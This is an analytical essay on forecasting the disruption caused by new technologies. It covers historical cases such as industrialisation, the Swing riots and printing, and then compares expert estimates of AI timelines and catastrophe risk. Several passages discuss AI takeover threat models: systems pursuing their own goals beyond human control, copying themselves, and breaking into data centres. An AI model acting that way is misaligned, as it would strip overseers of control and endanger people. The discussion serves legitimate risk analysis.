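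The answer also depends on what would have happened without industry. Britain's population grew by about 1.1% a year between 1770 and 1820, three times as fast as before. Crafts calculates that under earlier conditions the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25%. Compared with that, the actual rise of 11.6% was a good result. But the comparison assumes the population would have grown just as fast without industry, which is doubtful if new jobs allowed people to marry earlier.

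### Deaths in the towns

The essay's evidence on health is that mortality "shot up" in the mid-nineteenth century because of the "urban penalty", the higher death rate in towns than in the countryside. That penalty existed long before factories. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) reports that 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies in mid-eighteenth-century London died before their first birthday, compared with about 180 nationally. By 1850, infant mortality in Liverpool and Manchester was no higher than it had been in small market towns a century earlier.

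National life expectancy rose between about 1760 and 1820, during the first decades of industrialisation, and then stayed roughly level until the 1870s. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney argue that the fast-growing industrial towns suffered a disaster while the national average held level. They put life expectancy in the largest towns at only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, and blame local governments that would not pay for clean water and decent housing. However, their evidence that life expectancy in these towns had fallen since the 1820s comes from one city, Glasgow.

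Davenport compared many towns and rural areas and found that deaths rose from about 1830, especially among children aged one to four. But deaths also rose in the countryside and abroad, and they stayed high until about 1870. A more dangerous form of scarlet fever fits that timing better than poor sanitation does. After Szreter and Mooney objected to the method, *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* (Davenport 2021) applied theirs and still found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy.

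Industry could have shortened lives on average even if no town became deadlier, because it drew people from villages into less healthy towns. Suppose, with invented figures, that life expectancy is 42 years in villages and 32 in towns. If the share of people in towns rises from 30% to 50% and nothing else changes, the national average falls from 39 to 37. A family that moved from a village to Manchester still faced a greater risk of losing a child. The movement into towns may explain why life expectancy stopped rising after 1820.

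Smallpox vaccination, which came into use just before 1800, also complicates the estimate. It prevented a great many deaths, so part of the early rise in life expectancy came from one of the essay's exceptions, and the industrial decades would look worse without it.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The evidence that machines cause unrest is stronger, because one study comes close to a natural experiment. In 1830, farm workers across England began burning barns and smashing machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. There were over 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive.

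*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to look for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others. This difference alone doesn't show that machines caused riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where workers were already angry, or machines and riots may both have been more common in certain kinds of place.

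To get around this, the researchers compared parishes with different soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to workers' mood. They also had fewer riots in 1830–1832, but not in earlier decades, before the machines had spread. From this comparison, the researchers estimated that each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more incidents.

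That figure looks implausibly large next to an average of 0.3 incidents per parish, but the machine records are very incomplete. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had appeared in the advertisements. If the records missed about nine machines in ten everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the effect of one real machine was closer to 0.7 incidents.

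Machines were not the only cause of the riots. Only about 5% of parishes had a recorded machine, so even with twice the risk of a riot, they made up about a tenth of the parishes with riots. The true share must be higher because some machines went unrecorded. But a bad harvest, news of revolution in France and Belgium, and the loss of common land also contributed. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where displaced workers could more easily find other jobs.

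The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences. Neither Parliament nor the Crown fell. Caprettini and Voth describe unrest over technological unemployment as rare so far, though they warn that the calm may not last. Their study is good evidence that a labour-saving machine can cause violence, but it doesn't show how often new machines do so, because they chose to study the largest wave of unrest in English history.

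### Printing as a hard case

One essay disputes ChatGPT's suggestion that the printing press belongs with vaccines among the harmless technologies, because religious division, propaganda and war came before the full benefits of widespread literacy. Both classifications are defensible, depending on the length of the period considered.

Whether printing harmed those who lived through it depends on how long a period is counted. Johannes Gutenberg was printing Bibles in Mainz by 1455, and by 1500 more than two hundred European towns had presses. For the first generation, printing was probably harmless or good for nearly everyone except some of the scribes who copied books by hand. Martin Luther's protest against the Church began in 1517 and the French Wars of Religion in 1562, after most of the first people to buy printed books had died. An estimate covering the first two centuries would include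 these events and the Thirty Years' War.

There is some evidence that printing helped the Reformation spread. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Presses spread outwards from Mainz, so Rubin used each city's distance from it much as Caprettini and Voth used soil. But his finding doesn't show that printing caused religious wars. The Hussite Wars, fought over religion in Bohemia, ended in 1434, before Gutenberg's press existed. Venice was one of Europe's greatest printing centres, yet it remained Catholic and had no religious civil war.

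A study of printing and violence would need a list of cities with the date of each one's first press and every outbreak of religious fighting, including those before 1450. Researchers could then check whether violence rose after a press arrived, compared with similar cities that didn't have one yet. They would also have to separate the effect of being near Mainz from the effects of being near Wittenberg, where Luther taught, or being ruled by a prince who wanted the Church's land. Even a clear result would apply only to local fighting, because a war between kings could reach a city whether or not it had a press.

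### Lists chosen by outcome

The essay's main problem is how its cases were chosen, and better evidence on each case would not solve it. People call a technology a revolution only after it has changed a great deal, so a list of revolutions leaves out every invention that looked just as promising at the start but changed little. In the 1950s, for example, many people expected atomic energy to transform industry as steam had done, but it isn't among the essay's five largest transformations.

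Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 technologies looked widely useful in their first ten years. Ten became revolutions, and eight of those harmed most people at first. The other 90 changed much less, and four of them did harm.

| Class | Harmful cases | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies later called revolutions | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Technologies that looked widely useful at the start | 12 of 100 | 12% |

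A forecaster looking at a new technology doesn't yet know whether it will be a revolution, so the base rate is 12%. The 80% rate applies only if the forecaster already has good reason to expect a revolution, and that reason has to come from evidence about the technology, not from the list of revolutions.

Selection can also affect the verdicts. ChatGPT first answered a neutral question about the five technologies' near-term effects with benefits such as cheap, strong tools. It made a case against all five only when the author asked the leading question. One could make a plausible case against almost any invention, including the bicycle.

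To avoid both problems, a forecaster should define the class by features that people could have seen early on. For example, the class could include every technology that at least three unrelated industries adopted within twenty years of its first sale. The explanation given for the exceptions, "Directly good things are good", is circular, but it suggests another usable feature. Anyone in 1800 could have seen that a vaccine prevents one disease while a steam engine replaces labour in many trades.

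### Scoring seven technologies

Nobody has compiled such a class, so the next table uses well-known general-purpose technologies. These are also selected partly by outcome, since a technology has to spread widely to qualify. The table can still show how much the rate depends on whose harm counts. The second column is "yes" if most people in the societies that adopted the technology were worse off in health or income for the first thirty years or so of wide use. The third column applies the same test to the people the technology displaced.

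| Technology | Most people worse off? | Displaced people worse off? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Unclear | Yes | Height fell in some regions but not others; in Britain, incoming farmers replaced foragers |
| Writing | Unclear | Unclear | Almost no evidence about ordinary people |
| Ironworking | Unclear | Unclear | Better tools and better weapons arrived together |
| Printing | No | Yes | Religious wars came later; some scribes lost work |
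| Steam and factories | Unclear | Yes | Wages stagnated or rose; weavers and threshers lost income |
| Electricity | No | Yes | Homes and factories gained; lamplighters lost work |
| Computers and the internet | No | Yes | Living standards kept rising; typists lost work |

Other people would score some of these differently. The essay, for instance, treats electricity and computers as a single harmful case, and its reasoning would probably change every "unclear" in the second column to "yes". The rates below show how much such choices matter.

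| What is counted | Harmful cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's five transformations, using its verdicts | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Those five, its six exceptions and printing, using its verdicts | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Seven technologies, harm to most people | 0 to 4 of 7 | 0–57% |
| Seven technologies, harm to displaced people | 5 to 7 of 7 | 71–100% |

The last rate is high mainly because the standard is easy to meet. Even the smallpox vaccine put people out of work who had made a living from an older, riskier form of inoculation. A forecaster can be almost certain that a widely used technology will leave some people worse off, so it is more useful to estimate how many people and for how long.

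### What a handful of cases can support

There is little evidence on how often technological revolutions harmed most of the people who lived through them. Counting each unclear case as half a harmful case gives two out of seven, or 29%. The 95% range is about 7% to 65%, using the same Jeffreys prior as the count of catastrophes. The essay's five out of five would not prove much either, even if the five were a random sample, because a true rate of 55% would produce five harmful cases in a row about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

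These cases show that new technology has not always benefited people from the start, since British workers waited decades for a substantial rise in wages. But they don't establish that large technological changes normally make most people worse off for generations, because the two cases that seem to show this best are both disputed.

These revolutions are much less useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe. Losing three centimetres of height, or thirty years of wage growth, is a serious harm to many people, but it isn't mass death. Britain's population grew rapidly while wages stagnated, and early farming populations grew too. Industrial weapons helped make the World Wars as deadly as they were, but the First World War began more than a century after the first steam-powered mills, so a study of the first generation to live through industrialisation would miss that kind of harm.

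None of the seven technologies is known to have killed 1% of humanity within any ten-year period in its first thirty years of wide use, but seven cases are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each had a 35% chance of doing so, there would be about a 5% chance that none did (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05).

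## Deciding how far AI should move the estimate

AI caused none of the events counted so far, so a forecaster has to decide how far to depart from those counts because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would justify staying close to the record of past technologies. Steinhardt thinks AI has too much in common with plagues and armies to stay close to that record. Karnofsky compares AI with rarer changes, such as the start of farming or industry. Others, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubt that any comparison can settle the question and prefer to reason from causes.

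People can hold more than one of these positions, because they mostly concern different kinds of disruption. Someone could expect jobs to change slowly and still fear mass death.

### Slow spread, as with electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its methods improve quickly. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology. Such technologies transform an economy only after people have turned new methods into products, learned to use them, and changed their organisations and laws to suit, and each of these stages has its own speed limit. They present this slow transformation as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

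A few months later, in a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warned against confusing access with use. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

Figures on adoption can seem to conflict because they measure different stages. According to International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026), Stanford's AI Index found that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025. A firm can count as a user if a single department has adopted it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, cites earlier figures in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.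 Those two American figures are now old, and neither measures how much more people produced.

Software is a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and use the newest tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of AI tool up to autonomous agents made 180% more "commits", or saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people's total use of new apps didn't rise.

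Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. Somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release, and AI has sped up those steps much less. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally, which is an assumption made here to keep the example simple, output at one stage of the work is:

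output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the AI and human contributions both start at 1, doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%. Making it infinite raises output by only 26%, because the human contribution then becomes the limit.

That ceiling disappears if AI takes over the human half as well. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. The blogger suggests it could do so if companies pay people to record themselves doing a task and add the recordings to the next training run. The software data are compatible with slow movement in that direction. Autocomplete tools alone raised releases by 10%, while all the tools together raised them by 30%. The study doesn't cover software that firms write for their own use, where the effect might be larger or smaller.

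AI research is the most important case, because progress there might not depend on customers adopting AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, in which progress depends on repeated use in the real world, with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) emerges inside a laboratory. AI systems already do a growing share of the work of AI research, including much of the programming. If they came to do nearly all of it, each generation of AI could build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

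Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks. But they concede in the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise says that the framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs.

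In their latest statement, they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. This is good evidence that the agents couldn't yet do open-ended research alone. It is weaker evidence about how fast a laboratory could work if people chose the questions and agents did the rest, though the software results suggest that choosing the questions would then become the main constraint.

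Slow effects so far don't show that AI belongs in the same reference class as electricity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects could be gradual at first and still lead to something unlike any past technology. Even so, the record of steam and electricity is a good starting point for forecasting economic reorganisation, because firms, schools and courts have to change before most jobs can.

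The history of electricity is a poor starting point for estimating the risk of mass death, because a weapon can kill many people without being widely adopted. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later, while nuclear power stations took decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. Their safety argument relies on a separate claim that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so isn't especially hard. The history of electricity provides no evidence about that claim, because generators don't have goals.

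### What AI shares with plagues and armies

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt also looked for common causes. He found that the arrival of a new technology does not by itself justify an estimate far above the base rate, because no past technology has directly killed 1% of humanity. The disasters came mainly from large natural events, self-replicating organisms whose victims had no defences, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power.

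AI resembles two of these in that it can copy itself and adapt quickly through training. Steinhardt also thinks developers could train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas evolution adapted humans to groups of about 150. He adds that lost jobs could lead to political unrest, and that AI might speed up the design of dangerous pathogens. But AI could also help prevent famines and make people richer. Overall, he estimates a 5% chance, without AI, that some catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within 25 years, and he thinks AI adds ten percentage points.

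Technology has contributed to mass death through war and disease, so the claim that it hasn't directly caused mass death depends heavily on the word "directly". In the First World War, railways carried millions of soldiers to the front, and artillery killed most of those who died in battle. Ships brought smallpox to Mexico, and troopships helped spread influenza in 1918. Technology arguably contributed to all five of the wars and epidemics among the eleven strict catastrophes since 1500. The other six were famines, which better farming and transport have made rarer.

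A technology can contribute to a war without making it deadlier, though. By Steinhardt's figures, the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century killed a larger share of humanity than the Second World War did, although the rebellion's death toll is very uncertain. Without railways and artillery, different wars might have killed as many people. The record is still less reassuring about technology than Steinhardt's starting point suggests, but it doesn't show that each new technology makes mass death more likely. It does suggest that AI could contribute to a catastrophe as ships and railways did, without copying itself or pursuing its own goals.

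A harder problem is that Steinhardt started from disasters and looked for what they had in common, while a forecaster needs to know how often things with those features cause disasters. Every plague involved a self-replicating organism, but most bacteria are harmless to people. Armies are coordinated groups, but so are orchestras and insurance companies, which rarely cause disasters. Tversky and Kahneman's clinician made the same mistake about depressed patients.

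Steinhardt himself explains why most predators and germs don't wipe out their victims. Prey evolve better defences, a predator that eats too much of its prey starves, and a germ that kills too many hosts has nowhere left to spread. The exceptions are usually newcomers that the victims haven't adapted to and that don't depend on any one victim for survival. He could reply that AI fits this narrower description, and that almost no other technology both replicates and coordinates. But as far as anyone knows, only humans have combined those abilities with the power to reshape whole continents, so the narrower class that fits AI better has only one member.

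The comparison is also imperfect because a virus copies itself using its victim's cells, while a copy of an AI system needs chips and electricity that people own and can switch off. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s without killing people on anything like this scale. An AI system that could earn money or break into data centres would be harder to stop, so the comparison becomes more convincing as AI becomes more capable.

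Shared features are a reason to raise the estimate for mass death, but they don't determine by how much. Someone could accept every step of the comparison and add one percentage point, or thirty. Steinhardt gives no calculation for the extra ten points in his post and says he will justify them in a sequel. Spread evenly over 25 years, they come to about 0.4% a year, two to four times the rate he or a direct count would give for all other causes of such a catastrophe combined.

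### Farming, industry and the arrival of humans

Karnofsky asks how much proof a forecast of radical change should need. World output has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, but Karnofsky points out that growth mostly accelerated over the longer run. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. If farming and industry both changed the pace of growth, and AI might automate the research behind new inventions, then forecasters shouldn't dismiss another change as too strange.

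Karnofsky tested this with a report that considers only how long people have been trying to build AI that could do all the work of research, how much effort they have spent, and that they hadn't succeeded by 2021. The method extends Laplace's rule of succession. Karnofsky's own estimates, also from 2021, are higher than the report's.

| AI able to automate research arrives by | Estimate from past effort alone | Karnofsky's estimate |
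|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | Over 10% |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% |

The two columns are close for 2036, so the claim doesn't need extraordinary evidence. They are far apart for 2060, and the difference has to come from facts about AI itself. Both columns are about when the technology arrives, not the chance that it does harm.

The economist Robin Hanson uses the same history more boldly. He divides it into growth modes, long periods in which the human economy doubled at a fairly steady pace. By his rough figures, it doubled every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore sped growth up about 250 times, and industry about 67 times. If another shift were as large as either, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

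Two shifts are too few to show how large a third would be, or whether one is coming. The data are also poor. Nobody measured output before modern times, so the early figures come mostly from estimates of population. The estimated chance of another shift also depends heavily on how we measure time. If we count in years from the start of farming, about 10,000 years ago, the rise of industry is the only shift in the record. A rate of one in 10,000 years gives a 0.25% chance of another shift in the next 25 years.

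We could count doublings of the economy instead of years. On Hanson's figures, the economy doubled about ten times in the farming era, and it has doubled about seven times since 1800. At 3% growth, it will double about once more in the next 25 years. One shift in 17 doublings gives about a 6% chance of another in that time, which is more than twenty times the estimate from counting years, though both are based on the same single event.

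Steinhardt raised a similar question about catastrophes. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years, so if catastrophes happened at a constant rate per doubling, they should have become far more frequent. He didn't see that in his data. This is a reason not to estimate the rate of mass death per doubling of output, but it doesn't settle whether to estimate changes in growth that way.

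The arrival of a more capable species is a much more worrying comparison. According to Steinhardt, about 34% of mammal species went extinct between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% at the usual rate. The losses were smallest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Humans probably caused most of the extinctions in Australia and on islands, while a changing climate seems to have mattered more in Eurasia. People did much of the damage unintentionally, by burning vegetation or bringing rats and dogs ashore.

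This case provides more evidence than a single event would, because humans reached many separate lands and similar losses followed in several of them. But the newcomer was always the same species, so we can't tell from the pattern whether intelligence, hunting or appetite caused the losses. Steinhardt couldn't find a study of how often cleverer species wipe out less clever ones. The only related study he found suggested that cleverer mammals were more likely to survive.

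People also design and train AI systems, whereas mammoths had no way to shape human goals. That could be a great advantage, but only if developers can reliably give the systems the goals they intend. How well the comparison with extinct mammals applies to AI therefore depends on whether people can control AI systems, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety, and we can't learn that from the fossil record.

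Another objection, that institutions have always absorbed great changes in the end, depends on whose experience the forecaster counts. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) finds no complete break in history and lists seven events that came close, including the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. European states absorbed the exchange, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it, and most of the people of the Americas died.

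Makrehchi more usefully suggests comparing AI with nuclear weapons for the risk of disaster, the Industrial Revolution for the effect on work, and personal computers and the internet for how it spreads. Each kind of disruption then has its own reference class. This approach doesn't resolve the disagreement about mass death, because nuclear weapons are a single case with only eighty years of history.

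### Reasoning from causes

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in 2008 on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson wanted forecasters to use concepts that had already explained many past cases, such as economists' models of growth, and distrusted new ones invented for AI. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when a case closely resembles many earlier ones, as when students estimate how long an essay will take, but fails when the causes are new. An observer 50,000 years ago could have noted that no animal had built a city in the previous 65 million years and wrongly predicted that none would in the next 50,000.

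People who disagree about AI can keep proposing reference classes indefinitely. One suggests the internet, another the first humans, and each can explain why the other's choice doesn't fit. Yudkowsky concluded that forecasters have to work out and argue about how AI would produce its effects.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had come to use the term for trend lines, loose analogies, deference to experts and a general suspicion of strange ideas, as well as for reference classes. The evidence from forecasting tournaments supports only some of these. A person who says "the outside view suggests AI will be fine" may be making a hunch sound as if it were based on a careful count of past cases. Kokotajlo suggested dropping the term and naming the actual method.

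Almost any causal argument can sound convincing. Historians with full archives still disagree about what caused the revolts of the 1640s, so an argument about machines that don't exist yet deserves even less confidence. The claim that AI is different can also become impossible to refute, which makes it of little use for forecasting. If today's systems fail at some task, the claim's defenders can say that more capable ones will succeed, and they can dismiss any precedent by saying that no past technology was intelligent.

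The best reply is that some causal forecasts have been tested. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, write in their guide that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate". He has conceded that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected the slowest progress. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters are best known for relying on base rates, so this is some evidence that knowledge of causes helps people forecast what AI will be able to do.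 The sample isn't large, though, and the forecasts all covered one period in which AI improved quickly. A slow period would have favored the more cautious forecasters.

Causal reasoning doesn't bring people into agreement either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and use the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. Overall, the evidence favours relying more on causal reasoning to forecast AI's abilities over the next few years, and more on base rates to forecast how societies will respond.

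### What current forecasts are about

Recent forecasts about AI seem to disagree widely, partly because they answer different questions. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task. Their median date for machines fully automating human labour, which also requires employers to adopt them, was 2116, but a headline could report either date as the year AI overtakes humans.

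The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 with an unusually strict definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

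If it happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. On the same condition, the experts also gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens this century gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The panel also estimated how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans. Electricity was the most popular comparison, but the experts thought AI was just as likely to belong in one of the two rarer classes. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and both groups had raised their estimates since the previous summer.

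These estimates may already be too cautious. The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of "Minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50%. He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do. He is much more confident than the panel, but his milestone is less demanding. Minimal AGI could exist for years before any system beat the best professionals in every field at a reasonable price, so both forecasts could be right.

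Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and that people would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen would have of stopping the US military.

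Christiano also puts the risk of AI takeover at about 10% for the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). In an interview, he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

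| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most of the panel agree that strictly defined AGI exists | Before 2100 | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI is as important as agriculture or the rise of humans | 2040 | 35% |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" exists | By 2028 | About 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence could overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Within a year | About 33% |
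| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if companies don't take proactive steps | Within three years | Near 50% |

Christiano's two takeover figures aren't consistent with a constant hazard. At 10% a year, the chance over three years would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. For the three-year chance to reach 50%, the hazard would have to rise to about 25% in each of the second and third years. He may well expect such a rise, but the three-year figure is also conditional, which could explain part of the difference.

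None of the forecasts in the table estimates the probability of mass death. Legg's and the panel's are about what AI can do and how much it matters, and AI could matter a great deal by doing good or harm. Christiano's is about a takeover, which would be an extreme political breakdown. He thinks it reasonably likely, but not certain, that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, so the chance of a takeover with mass death is lower than the chance of a takeover. Using either man's 50% as the probability of catastrophe would therefore misrepresent his forecast.

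Christiano and the panel still disagree widely after allowing for their different definitions. Christiano puts a one-in-three probability on superintelligence existing within a year. The panel gave only about a 20% chance that AGI, which need only outperform strong professionals, would exist by 2039. They disagree about the pace of AI research, which lists of past wars or inventions will not resolve.

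### Testing the claim that this time is different

To decide whether a claim about AI's novelty should change the estimate, a forecaster can reasonably ask the person making it to identify the feature that makes AI different, the past cases that had that feature, and the mechanism by which it would lead to the predicted disruption.

The claim that people are adopting AI unusually fast fails this test. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads gained their first users at least as quickly as ChatGPT did. Neither product reorganised the economy. Rapid sign-ups can lead to job losses only if people go on to change how they work, so early user numbers shouldn't move the estimate.

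The claim that AI could eventually do everything a worker does holds up much better. The closest past case is probably the horse. Motor vehicles and tractors took over nearly all the work horses did, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Theahura suggests a way AI could similarly replace workers, by training on recordings of people doing their jobs. Horses couldn't retrain, vote or buy the products, so the comparison probably overstates the danger to people. The decline also took about 45 years. The claim justifies a higher estimate for economic reorganisation, but not by itself for a collapse of employment within ten years.

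AI helps to build its successors, which is often said to make it unique, but earlier technologies also aided their own development. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades. These loops sped up progress without making it explosive, because people still did essential parts of the work. A loop in which people did no essential work would be new. The claim that AI is unique therefore holds only for systems that can choose research questions and judge results as well as write code, and the rejected papers suggest that AI agents hadn't reached that point by mid-2026.

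Steinhardt identifies the features behind the comparison with plagues and armies, and there are plenty of past cases, but part of the mechanism is missing. Someone who wants to add ten points for mass death should be able to explain how AI systems would get weapons or control of vital supplies, and why people would fail to stop them. Forecasters can then look for evidence on each step. For example, security researchers can measure whether AI systems break into well-defended computers, and biologists can test how much the systems help a novice handle a pathogen.

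A mechanism should change only the estimate for the kind of disruption it leads to. For example, evidence that AI can replace programmers bears directly on the chance of economic reorganisation, but affects the chance of mass death only through further steps.

The same test applies to people who say this time is not different. They should name what slowed earlier technologies in transforming the economy and check whether it also applies to AI. Electricity spread slowly partly because owners had to rebuild their factories, whereas most office software needs no new building. But hospitals still have to satisfy regulators, and firms still have to decide whom to trust with a decision. If AI systems start making those decisions too, electricity's history will be a much poorer guide.

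## Working out a forecast and updating it

To reach a probability, a forecaster combines a count from history with a view about AI. The two worked forecasts in this section cover mass death and economic reorganisation. All their figures for AI's effect are illustrative, because there is no record to take them from.

### A catastrophe by 2050

The event is a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least 1% of the world's population within a decade and begins between the start of 2027 and the end of 2050, a period of 24 years. Steinhardt's count since 1500 gives a rate of about 0.02 a year. With no allowance for AI, the chance is:

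1 − exp(−0.02 × 24) = 1 − exp(−0.48) ≈ 38%

The forecaster then adds a hazard for catastrophes that would not happen without AI. If that hazard is, for illustration, 0.01 a year, the total is 0.03 a year and the chance rises to 1 − exp(−0.72), or 51%.

Hazards add because the world gets through the period safely only if it avoids both kinds of catastrophe. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is exp(−0.48) × exp(−0.24), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Adding the probabilities instead, 21% for AI and 38% for everything else, gives 59%, which is too high because it counts twice the 8% of cases in which both happen.

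The next table repeats the calculation for three AI hazards and three readings of history. The 1% rate comes from the weighted count that allows for the decline of famine and perhaps of war. The last column uses only the 77 years from 1950 to 2026, which had no such catastrophe. With a Jeffreys prior and no events in n years, the chance of at least one in the next m years is 1 − √(n ÷ (n + m)). For the next 24 years, that is 1 − √(77 ÷ 101), or 13%.

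| Yearly hazard from AI (illustrative) | AI alone | Record since 1500 (2% a year) | Weighted record (1% a year) | Record since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38% | 21% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 40% | 23% | 15% |
| 1% | 21% | 51% | 38% | 31% |
| 2% | 38% | 62% | 51% | 46% |

The totals can hide disagreement about AI. Two people who put the AI hazard at 0.1% and 1% a year differ tenfold, but if both use the record since 1500 and publish only their totals, readers will see 40% and 51% and may think they nearly agree. A journalist could also present the 40% as a warning about AI, when 38 of the 40 points come from the record of famines, wars and epidemics. It is better to publish the figure for AI alone next to the total.

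The choice of historical period matters less for people who think AI is more dangerous. The three records give figures that are 25 percentage points apart in the first row but only 16 in the last.

Steinhardt adds ten percentage points for AI, or about 0.4% a year, to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The table uses a 1% threshold, which any such catastrophe would also meet, so his figure is a minimum for the risk AI adds there. Anyone who accepts it and takes the record since 1500 as the base rate should expect at least a 44% chance of a catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity by 2050.

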